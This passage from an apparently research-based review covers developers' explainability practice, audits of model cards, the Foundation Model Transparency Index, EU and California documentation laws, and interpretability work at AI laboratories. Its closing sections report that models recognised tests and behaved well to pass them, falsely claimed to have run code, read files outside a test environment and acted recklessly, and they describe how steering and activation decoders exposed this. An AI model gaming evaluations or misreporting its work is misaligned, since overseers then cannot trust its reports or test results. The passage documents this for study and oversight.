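Part of this change may come from whom researchers interviewed. Job titles such as "responsible AI engineer" were rare in 2019, and researchers who recruit people with such titles will hear about formal procedures. Vaast (2025), one of the studies in the review, avoids this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They perceived a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, but this shift concerns ethics in general and is a change in stated importance more than in practice.

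Deng and colleagues cite German practitioners who described laws, clients and company policies that required explanations. These practitioners appear to come from the interviews by Habiba and colleagues, in which most participants had no standard practice for producing explanations. Companies may have formalised requirements for explanations faster than methods for producing them.

Throughout the period, studies report that practitioners lack expertise or training and that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention each problem, though these figures cover fairness and privacy as well as explainability. Studies from 2023 to 2025 also found, as Kaur and colleagues had earlier, that people misread explanation tools and trust them too much. Teams often don't know who is responsible for formal documentation, models change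 faster than anyone can update it, and filling it in can become a formality.

The gap has therefore probably narrowed at companies that now employ people to work on it, though the review can't show by how much because only two of its 161 studies ran controlled experiments. Deng and colleagues found little research on generative AI and called for studies of laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Improvements in how banks document their credit models may not extend to the companies behind the most widely used chatbots.

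### Why developers do less than they value

A developer who considers explainability important but does little about it may lack support, lack a method that works, or have a good reason to withhold an explanation. To tell these reasons apart, it helps to ask what would change if the bank gave its developers an extra month and a manager who supports the work.

#### Incentives and time

If a team has a suitable explainability method but never gets round to using it, an extra month would solve the problem. In that case, the work is missing because it is a low priority, though often for the company rather than the developer. One builder interviewed by Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky said that managers would enforce transparency only if it became mandatory, and that employees could discuss ethics as long as it didn't lead to a commercially disadvantageous decision.

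Deng and colleagues report that practitioners often have to fit their evaluations into schedules set by product teams, and meet resistance when their work would cost money or delay a launch. Baldassarre and colleagues similarly found that lack of time was the most common reason given for leaving known problems unfixed. A small start-up that may run out of money in three months has less choice about its priorities than a large bank.

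Incentives are another reason engineers receive most of the explanations. Debugging makes a model more accurate, which benefits the team immediately, while a clear refusal letter mainly benefits the applicant. Some companies in the review put more effort into explainability once customers asked for it, which suggests they could have done more earlier.

Pressure from regulators can have the same effect. Four of the 14 people Habiba and colleagues interviewed named legal requirements as a reason for explaining their models. Legal compliance was, however, among the weakest motives in Mozilla's survey, which came out before the EU adopted its AI Act. Pressure from above also doesn't guarantee good work. A research scientist told Bhatt and colleagues that explainability was "strongly advised and marketed by higher-ups", and the researchers found that it sometimes became a formality.

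#### Weak methods

Even with an extra month, the bank's developers would lack a method that reliably explains several hundred decision trees to an applicant. Bhatt and colleagues found that explanations often disagreed with what experts in the field believed, so some organisations had people check them before users saw them. Some explanations also took too long to compute while a user waited. Others described the smallest change that would reverse a decision, but that change can be impossible, such as becoming ten years younger.

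Developers also have little guidance on which method to choose. Respondents to Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey named 16 different techniques just for scoring features. Eighteen had chosen a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and only ten because rigorous research supported it. Research has not helped them much. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences. About 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution, and only 11% included a user study.

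This is mostly inability, and it could explain why larger companies in McKinsey's survey were no more likely than others to address explainability. But when an explanation disagrees with an expert, the explanation may misrepresent the model, in which case the bank is right not to send it to applicants. Or it may correctly show that the model relies on a meaningless pattern, in which case withholding it hides a flaw in the model. A company can't use weak explanation methods as an excuse unless it has found out which is true.

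Companies can also avoid post hoc methods by choosing an interpretable model. Half the people whom Habiba and colleagues interviewed believed that explainability reduces accuracy, and one said that "better explainability leads to poor results." That is a defensible reason to use a complex model only if the team has built both kinds and found a large difference in accuracy. In the census task, the GAM was about as accurate as the decision trees, though this may not hold for other datasets.

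#### Unclear audiences

Developers often don't know who an explanation is for or what that person needs. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations had no framework for deciding why they wanted explanations. When Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky asked for the right way to deliver transparency to different groups, half of their participants did not answer. Interviewees made remarks such as "The hardest question!" and none gave a concrete answer.

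*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a one-day follow-up workshop that brought together academics, industry experts, legal scholars and policymakers to develop a shared language. Partnership on AI's *Explainable AI in Practice Falls Short of Transparency Goals* recommends that organisations consider who will receive an explanation, what those people need to know and why.

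A data scientist can't work out alone what would help a rejected applicant, but the bank could ask some applicants or hire someone who knows how to. Deng and colleagues found that teams working on responsible AI were particularly short of designers and others who work with users. When a company has known about this problem for years and still hasn't asked its users anything, the cause looks more like low priority than inability.

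#### Trade secrets, privacy and gaming

Developers would still have some reasons to withhold explanations even with unlimited time and perfect methods. The clearest is that people can use an explanation to cheat the system. A respondent to Mozilla's survey who worked on fraud detection did not want to reveal to fraudsters how the system caught them, and another worried about helping people write malware that evades detection. A practitioner interviewed by Habiba and colleagues gave the similar example of car insurance fraud, but accepted that customers might still need some explanation, partly for legal reasons.

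Gaming is a much weaker objection to explaining loan decisions. If an applicant learns that high debt led to a refusal and pays some of it off, the bank has a safer customer. Applicants can cheat only if the model relies on information the bank doesn't verify or on factors unrelated to repayment, and the bank would want to fix either problem anyway.

Privacy can also justify replacing one kind of explanation with another, though not refusing to explain at all. If the bank explained a refusal by pointing to the past loans that most influenced the model, it could expose other customers' finances. Bhatt and colleagues note the more general risk that outsiders could use explanations to reconstruct private data from a model.

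Some builders in Mozilla's survey feared that transparency would threaten their companies' intellectual property, a concern that is hard to judge from outside. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky reply that transparency here means explaining and describing an algorithm, not disclosing it. For example, a bank can tell an applicant that their existing debt was too high without publishing any code, although a competitor who collected thousands of such explanations might learn something about the model.

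Companies can address many of these concerns by giving different people different amounts of detail. An insurer might tell a customer only that a claim needs further checks, while showing its auditors which features caused the claim to be flagged. If the auditors can't get an explanation either, fear of fraudsters is unlikely to be the real reason for withholding it.

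## Audits of what developers publish

In an audit, researchers read the documents that developers publish, such as model cards, and record what they contain. Surveys and interviews, by contrast, depend on what developers are willing to say. Recent audits have found that nearly all popular open models come with some documentation, but that information about training data and testing is often missing. The figures depend heavily on which documents the researchers read and what they counted.

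### How an audit works

Audits differ in which documents they cover. *What's documented in AI?*, the audit of about 32,000 model cards, covered every card on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) covered ten cards from the site: five drawn at random from 22 that earlier studies had praised, and five from the 30 models then attracting the most attention. A complete collection probably includes many abandoned student projects, while a sample of praised cards makes developers look better than they usually are.

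Researchers also have to decide how far to look beyond each card. *ES-Trace* (2026) checked the documentation of 26 code-writing models for 20 aspects of ethical sourcing. The cards alone contained no evidence for 55% of the model-aspect pairs. Following references to other documents, such as technical papers, reduced this to 34%. For example, none of the 26 cards used the standard field for carbon emissions, but some technical papers discussed emissions. An auditor or user who read only the cards would therefore have underestimated what these developers disclosed.

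The next step is to turn "transparency" into items that someone can score. Some items concern presence, such as whether a card has a section on limitations. Others concern quality, such as whether that section describes a failure the developer found in testing. If the bank's model card said only "This model may make mistakes", it would pass on presence and fail on quality. A computer can check thousands of documents for a section, but judging quality usually takes a person who knows the subject.

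Finally, researchers check whether different people give the same scores. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had two people independently score 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items each. The two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 answers. Some agreement would occur by chance, because most of the initial answers were "no", but two people who said "yes" at random 31% of the time, roughly the initial rate, would agree on only 57% of answers.

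A "no" may also mean that the researchers missed something. For six of the companies, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent repeat their search. On average, the agent found more than the researchers had for 13 of the 100 items, and less for eight.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

*What's documented in AI?* found that 32,111 (43%) of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face had a model card on October 1, 2022. But those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads, so most of the undocumented models had few users.

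The researchers used a program that searched headings and text for keywords, such as "CO2" for environmental impact. It found these sections:

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly filled in information they already had. Training sections often list the settings used to train the model, which a developer can copy from the code, whereas evaluation and limitations sections require someone to test the model and describe where it fails. The 2% figure for environmental impact overstates how many developers chose to disclose it, because automated model-building tools appear to have written 542 of the 639 sections. That leaves 97 cards, or 0.3% of all cards.

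Many of the sections that did exist contained little information. About 27% of evaluation sections discussed results, and these usually gave overall scores rather than the separate scores for each group that Mitchell and colleagues had recommended. The true percentage may be higher, because the program removed tables, where developers often put results, before analysing the text. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not a diagnostic tool, and about half discussed limitations of the model itself.

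The share of cards with a limitations section was also falling by about 0.3 percentage points a week, after accounting for the type of model. The number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks, so the decline could have come from newcomers writing shorter cards rather than from developers deleting these sections or losing interest in them.

The researchers also tested whether better cards attract users. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. Weekly downloads rose by 29% for one batch of 16 models, while a comparison group showed no significant change. Downloads of the other 26 models rose no faster than those of the comparison group. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, but the weeks they measured for the smaller batch also included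 Thanksgiving. The benefit to developers is therefore uncertain. A basic card seems quick to write, though 40 minutes would not be enough to test a model on different groups of people.

#### Popular open models in 2026

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, the numbers it learned in training, and run it without the developer's involvement. These were the results:

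| What the documentation included | Share of 500 models |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |
| A policy on acceptable uses | 21.2% |

In 2022, 43% of all models on the site had model cards. The figure of 99.6% from 2026, little more than three years later, covers only the most popular models, which were already much more likely to have cards in 2022. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show how much the use of model cards rose.

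The share of cards with useful safety information is probably well below 75%. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for safety-related keywords and found that safety sections often relied on general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content". Such a warning can match the keywords without explaining how the developer tested the model, which failures occurred or what caused them.

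The share of models with an acceptable use policy depends on whether policies published outside the model card are counted. Chae and colleagues left out Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models because the models' cards don't mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so including them would raise the share from 21.2% to 40.4%. The higher figure better reflects what Alibaba has disclosed, though the lower one is closer to what a developer would learn from the card.

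Among these popular models, downloads didn't predict how much safety and governance information a model's card contained. The company that made the model was a better predictor; cards from Meta and Google contained more safety-related terms than Qwen's. This suggests company habits affect documentation more than user demand does. It also means a developer's own opinion of transparency may have little effect on the card.

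*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of them. In 2022, 15.4% of cards in a different sample had an evaluation section, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the samples differ and a card can mention a metric without having such a section. *AI Transparency Atlas* is also one of the few audits with an item close to explainability, and it found nothing about interpretability in more than 80% of the cards.

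Developers also often leave out where a model's training data came from. Chae and colleagues found that many open models are trained partly on the output of other models, but that developers rarely disclose this in a standard way. If the bank built a chatbot on such a model, the chatbot's developers might be unable to find out which other company's model had shaped its answers.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

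The Foundation Model Transparency Index audits companies instead of individual documents. Foundation models are large models, such as those behind chatbots, that developers can adapt to many uses. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have scored the companies that make them on 100 yes-or-no indicators. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

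In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern the resources used to build a model, including its training data, computing power and cost. Another 30 concern the model itself, including tests of its abilities and risks, and 36 concern its use, such as how the company enforces its rules for users. The index is good evidence about transparency but provides very little about explainability, because no indicator covers whether a user can get an explanation of a particular output. The closest one covers whether users can see the intermediate text that a model generates before answering.

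Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies for this edition. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six more from public information. The other ten declined or didn't reply, including one that said its team was too busy. Companies could respond to their initial scores, which raised the average by almost ten points. The final scores were as follows, with those for 2024 where the company took part in both years:

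| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 67 to 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | not scored | 32 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | not scored | 26 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | not scored | 14 |
| xAI | not scored | 14 |

(The project's reports give AI21 Labs' fall only as less than ten points.)

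The companies differ most in how much they disclose about building their models. IBM earned all 34 points in that area, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Only five of the 13 companies disclosed the size of their training data. Twelve published test results on their models' abilities, but only four published results on risks when they released the model. Only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat the ability tests, and none adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. Wan and colleagues point out that good ability results help sell a model, whereas risk results could expose a company to lawsuits.

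The wide variation in scores suggests that disclosure is largely a company's choice. Google declined to disclose its model's total cost because this would reveal confidential business information, yet IBM put the cost of one of its models at about $10 million and Writer gave a figure of $7 million to $8 million. But IBM and Writer sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask for such information before they buy, and their models cost relatively little. Their scores show that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business, but not how much the same disclosures would harm Google or OpenAI.

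Companies also became less willing to take part. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

#### How much of the fall was real

The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025 (reported elsewhere as 40 or 41). Both the rise and the fall partly reflect changes in the index, so Stanford HAI's summary of the latest change, "AI companies grew less transparent this year," is partly true.

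*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition but covered 14 companies instead of ten. The researchers asked companies to write reports for publication, whereas in 2023 they had searched for what companies had already published. As a result, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This increased transparency, but it doesn't show that companies were becoming more open of their own accord, because the researchers had asked for the information.

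In 2025, five companies left the index and four joined. Separating these changes from those at the nine companies scored in both years gives approximately this picture:

| Companies included | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 58 |
| The nine companies scored in both years, in 2024 | 55 |
| The same nine companies in 2025 | 49 |
| All 13 companies in 2025 | 41 |

Companies that took part in both years account for only about six points of the 17-point fall. The largest part, about eight points, comes from adding DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5. These four companies may have been just as secretive in 2024, when nobody scored them.

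Even the six points don't measure a change in disclosure alone, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new in 2025 and only nine stayed the same. Some indicators became stricter. A company could once earn a point for loosely describing what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for, so it could lose points even if it published the same information in both years. Other indicators became easier, such as those that now cover only the five largest data sources.

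Anthropic and Mistral also stopped writing their own reports, which probably lowered their scores. Companies that wrote reports averaged 54 points in 2025, compared with 25 for those that didn't. Part of this gap exists because companies that write reports are more open anyway. On six indicators for which the evidence had to be public already, such as released code, they averaged 4.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the others. But that gap is much smaller than the overall one, so writing a report seems to raise scores considerably.

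Individual disclosures provide the clearest evidence of a real decline:

- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 and named nobody in 2025.
- AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, along with the energy used in training.
- Meta had published a technical report on Llama 2, with the categories of risk it considered, but published no such report on Llama 4.
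- Mistral's 2024 entry was a model that anyone could download, while its 2025 entry was closed.

Several important companies became more secretive, while IBM and Writer became more open. The scores don't support the claim that the industry as a whole became almost a third less transparent in a year.

The index's website still lists the December 2025 edition as the latest. The journal version, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2026), covers the same edition, so there are no comparable scores yet for 2026, when new documentation laws began to take effect.

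### Legal duties to document

Developers wrote most of the documents in these audits voluntarily. The European Union and California now require some documentation, so what a company must disclose could differ from what its developers consider important.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies to document the architecture, training process and data practices of their general-purpose models, roughly the Act's term for foundation models. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), companies can meet most of the Act's requirements with confidential documents. A major exception is Article 53(1)(d), which requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The summary should help people such as authors and photographers find out whether a company may have used their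 work.

The EU's AI Office published a six-page template for the training data summary in July 2025. It covers public datasets, licensed data, data scraped from websites, user data and data from other AI models. The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but enforcement began on August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before the duty began.

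In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They did find four from less prominent developers, and a similar document from Microsoft that may not have been meant as a summary. They scored all five on 242 detailed items, giving full, half or no credit for each and more weight to important ones:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
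|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft's document responded to a question about whether the company had used public data with the statement that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". This does not answer the question, but a simple check for empty fields would have counted it as an answer.

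A developer can still score high with a short list of disclosures. Bria trained its model only on licensed data, for which the template asks relatively little, and Blankvoort and colleagues scored only the questions that applied. Their check on the scoring was also weaker than the Foundation Model Transparency Index's. One person scored each document and another reviewed it already knowing those scores, and they recorded no disagreements.

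The missing summaries are evidence of slow compliance, since several of the largest companies had released updated models after the duty began. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working out what the law required. But the search took place more than six months before enforcement began, when delay carried little risk, so it doesn't cover what these companies did once they could face penalties.

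#### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which excludes the bank's credit model and nearly all the models on Hugging Face. Companies must publish a framework for managing serious risks, disclose evidence about how they assess those risks, and report serious incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

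*OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of rules and cases, reproduces a passage from a law in which legislators noted that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The wide spread of scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index matches their observation.

Some evidence suggests that companies have responded. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) cites a "Frontier compliance framework (SB-53)" dated December 2025, which appears to be a company's document written to comply with the law. One document can't show whether companies now disclose more or have only retitled existing policies.

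*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies check the claims. More than a year after the law passed, the report still treats basic questions as open, including how detailed companies' safety frameworks should be and which companies the law should cover. Until regulators settle these questions, a company could publish a vague framework and reasonably believe it had complied. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the same subjects, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

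#### Have the laws changed what companies disclose?

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 13 companies, eight of which had signed at least part of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Those eight scored 11 points higher on average than the other five, but the difference falls to four points without IBM, which scored 95. Wan and colleagues don't think the code had affected the scores, because it came out while they were collecting information for the index. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

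They did find one change in content. Google added harmful manipulation, a risk named in the code, to its safety framework. They also expect the training-data summaries to raise scores, and wrote their 2025 indicators to match the EU template. A new edition would therefore be a good test of the law, particularly because most companies disclose little about their training data and few seem likely to volunteer more.

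### What audits can miss

Audits can't measure unpublished documents, such as a file on a bank's credit model that only regulators see. AI laboratories also keep fuller records than they publish. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lets employees request summaries of test results and allows the company to redact what it releases to the public.

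Published documents can also change after an audit. *Silent Revision* (2026) examines undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks. Blankvoort and colleagues saved a copy of every summary they scored, so others could tell which version each score referred to.

A point on the Foundation Model Transparency Index doesn't always mean that a company disclosed the information. In 2025, the index began to give companies a point if they said they didn't have a piece of information and named the company that did. This is fair to a developer that rents its computers and can't measure their energy use. But Writer scored 100% for data on how people use its model, although it had told the researchers that it lacked some of this data because its customers run the model themselves.

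The people who write these documents are also rarely the people who answer surveys. The cards in the 2022 Hugging Face data came from 6,392 accounts, and nobody knows how many of the account owners would call transparency important. At the large companies, developers are not the only people involved in publication. Companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index had four weeks to gather answers from different teams and decide what they were willing to release. Anthropic withheld information on 27 indicators, each time stating that it was proprietary. A company's score is therefore weak evidence of what its engineers would choose to publish.

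## Public records of interpretability work at leading laboratories

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can't replace their best systems with simpler, readable models, as a bank often can with a loan model, because nobody knows how to build a readable model that can do the same things. They instead rely on interpretability research, which mostly tries to work out what happens inside existing models. Anthropic now uses this research when it tests models before release. Outsiders can learn much less about how many people do the work, how much it costs, or whether its findings have ever delayed a release.

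### Statements and targets

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was advancing faster than the ability to understand it. He wrote that powerful systems might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027 and called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

The essay states Anthropic's goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei separately bet that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), researchers would have an "MRI for AI" that could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models.

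Amodei didn't define "most" or "reliably", so people may not agree at the end of 2027 on whether Anthropic has met the first goal. One experiment in the essay suggests a possible test. A team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in tasks, and other teams had to find it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. If Anthropic ran many such trials and published the success rate, the goal would become measurable.

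Amodei also had commercial reasons for his interest in interpretability. Some uses of AI, such as mortgage assessments, legally require explanations, and Anthropic hoped to gain an advantage in industries that value them. Amodei said competitors who didn't want this to happen should invest more in interpretability too, and he specifically urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to do so.

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years. Automated interpretability was part of the plan. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. This is the clearest public case of a laboratory's practice falling short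 of its stated priorities, though the promise covered much more than interpretability.

OpenAI continued its interpretability research. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes small models trained with most of their internal connections set to zero, which made it easier to trace how they performed simple tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that these models were far smaller than its leading ones.

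Google DeepMind's most detailed recent statement is more pessimistic than Amodei's. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, its mechanistic interpretability team wrote in late 2025 that nearly complete reverse-engineering of models still seemed far out of reach. (Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to identify the steps of a model's computation.)

### Staff and spending

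The field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. That figure includes researchers at universities and non-profits as well as companies.

Author lists give some idea of the effort inside the laboratories. Twenty people at Anthropic wrote *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). Staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined academics and non-profit researchers to write *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a long list of unsolved questions. But author lists don't show how long each person worked on a paper, and they may leave out engineers who build internal tools.

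None of the three companies appears to publish a budget for interpretability. Amodei asked competitors to allocate more resources to it without saying how much Anthropic allocates. Outsiders therefore cannot compare spending on interpretability with spending on making models more capable, which would be the most direct test of priorities.

The size of a laboratory's interpretability team is also an unreliable measure of how much interpretability work it does. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote that their new programme was broader than mechanistic interpretability and that they didn't particularly care what anyone called their team. The team's headcount could stay the same while the time it spent on reverse-engineering fell sharply. Publications are an unreliable measure too, since a laboratory may keep a commercially useful method secret and has little reason to write up a failed one.

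### Why Google DeepMind changed direction

Google DeepMind's researchers published disappointing results on sparse autoencoders, a method meant to break a model's internal state into concepts that people can recognise. They had spent much of 2024 on the method.

When a language model processes a word, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Single numbers in these lists rarely have a clear meaning, because the model packs more concepts into its activations than it has numbers to hold them. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation x as a sum of learned patterns:

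x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training makes the approximation as close as possible while keeping nearly all the f values at zero. If the method works, each remaining pattern corresponds to something a person can name, which researchers call a feature.

Amodei considered it a breakthrough that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one of its models, Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But Amodei estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would mean Anthropic had found about 3% of them at most.

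The Google DeepMind team judged its autoencoders by their approximation error at a given level of sparsity. The error fell, but the researchers couldn't tell what a smaller error allowed them to do. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that a classifier based on a few interpretable features would perform better on data unlike its training data, but this was mostly false. Results were also poor for unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). The team concluded that it had made "significant tactical errors" and could have progressed much faster.

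Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team now starts from a task with a measurable result and prefers the simplest method that works. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic in which a simple change to a model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

Some readers of the team's post objected to the new approach. One commenter argued that important discoveries usually come from curiosity and that their uses are nearly impossible to predict. Another, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, thought the disappointment had been foreseeable. The researchers didn't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with enough time and investment, and they didn't call for it to stop.

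Their view is compatible with Anthropic's 2027 goal if a partial understanding of a model is enough to detect most of its problems, just as a doctor can find a broken bone without understanding the whole body. But Anthropic also wants to detect deception, and a search that covers a small fraction of a model's concepts could miss the relevant ones. The two laboratories' public positions don't resolve whether partial understanding is enough.

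The change of direction is only weak evidence that Google DeepMind cares less about understanding its models. An audit that counted papers on sparse autoencoders would show the company's effort falling, even if the same researchers were doing more useful work.

### Interpretability in tests before release

Nanda's example was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic tested in 2025. The model's rate of bad behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests for misalignment had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Google DeepMind's team said this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them.

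Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern v in the activations associated with being tested, and subtracted some multiple of it while the model ran:

new activation = x − αv

With the pattern weakened, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. That figure isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because the correction was only partial and changing activations can have side effects. But the experiment gave Anthropic good reason to doubt the 0% result, which a document describing the model's features would not have done.

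#### Claude Mythos 5.1

By 2026, Anthropic was using a more elaborate method, the natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed. It has two parts, both starting as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activation.

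The training doesn't directly reward a text for being readable or true. A plausible explanation could therefore be wrong, as with the charts that misled data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts became more informative during training in three Claude models, and they checked their case studies with other methods. They also released code and trained autoencoders for popular open models. This lets outsiders test the method, but not check its findings about Claude, because Claude's weights are private.

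Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 devotes about four pages to this work. Anthropic gave a Claude-based investigator the texts, along with transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning. The investigator looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote or went beyond what its behaviour showed. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

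Anthropic describes ten kinds of behaviour. In one case, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one version "wins decisively" in its test runs, although the model had no way to run the code. The text decoded at that point included the words "never actually ran it in the session". A careful reader could have spotted the false claim without interpretability tools, but the decoded text adds evidence that the model internally represented the claim as invented, which makes an honest mistake less likely.

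In another case, the model responded well in a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user. The decoded texts described the conversation as a "reward-model scoring example", although nobody had mentioned grading. If a model recognises a conversation as a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence that it would behave well with a real user.

Anthropic judged that none of the ten behaviours indicated a significant misalignment concern. The transcripts came from a group already flagged as concerning, so the findings don't show how common the behaviours are. Most also came from an early version of the model, and the released version may be better or worse.

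#### Whether the findings affected a decision

In its account of these findings, Anthropic mentions no resulting change to the model or its release. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports that after reviewing its training data, it removed from future training runs some environments that had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials. Anthropic learned from an outside tester, rather than from its internal evaluations, that the model had read files outside its test environment, which suggests that reliable detection of most problems was still some way off in September 2026.

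Amodei compared interpretability to a medical scan that doctors repeat after treatment. The published results show a recurring problem. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless actions while internally representing them as transgressive. A similar pattern was among the ten behaviours in September. The newer model behaved better overall in Anthropic's automated tests, but the company didn't credit interpretability with the improvement.

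A scan that finds nothing serious may still have influenced the decision to release a model, because reassurance is a legitimate reason to go ahead. Outsiders can't distinguish such a scan from one that nobody took into account. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then relies on "vibes" to decide whether a model has crossed its risk thresholds, though usually with good results. Anthropic could make the role of interpretability clearer by stating before a test which findings would delay a release.

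#### The next Claude model

Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 contains a more quantitative analysis. As cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the company's behavioural tests, and a judge scored each one for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's internal recognition of being tested was connected to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

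The card has little information on how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, which is cheema's main criticism. The results would be too favourable if the model behaved better because it recognised a test, but could be too harsh if it took more risks because it treated the test as harmless fiction. One way to find out is to compare behaviour before and after weakening the model's recognition of tests, as researchers did with Sonnet 4.5.

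#### A different approach at OpenAI

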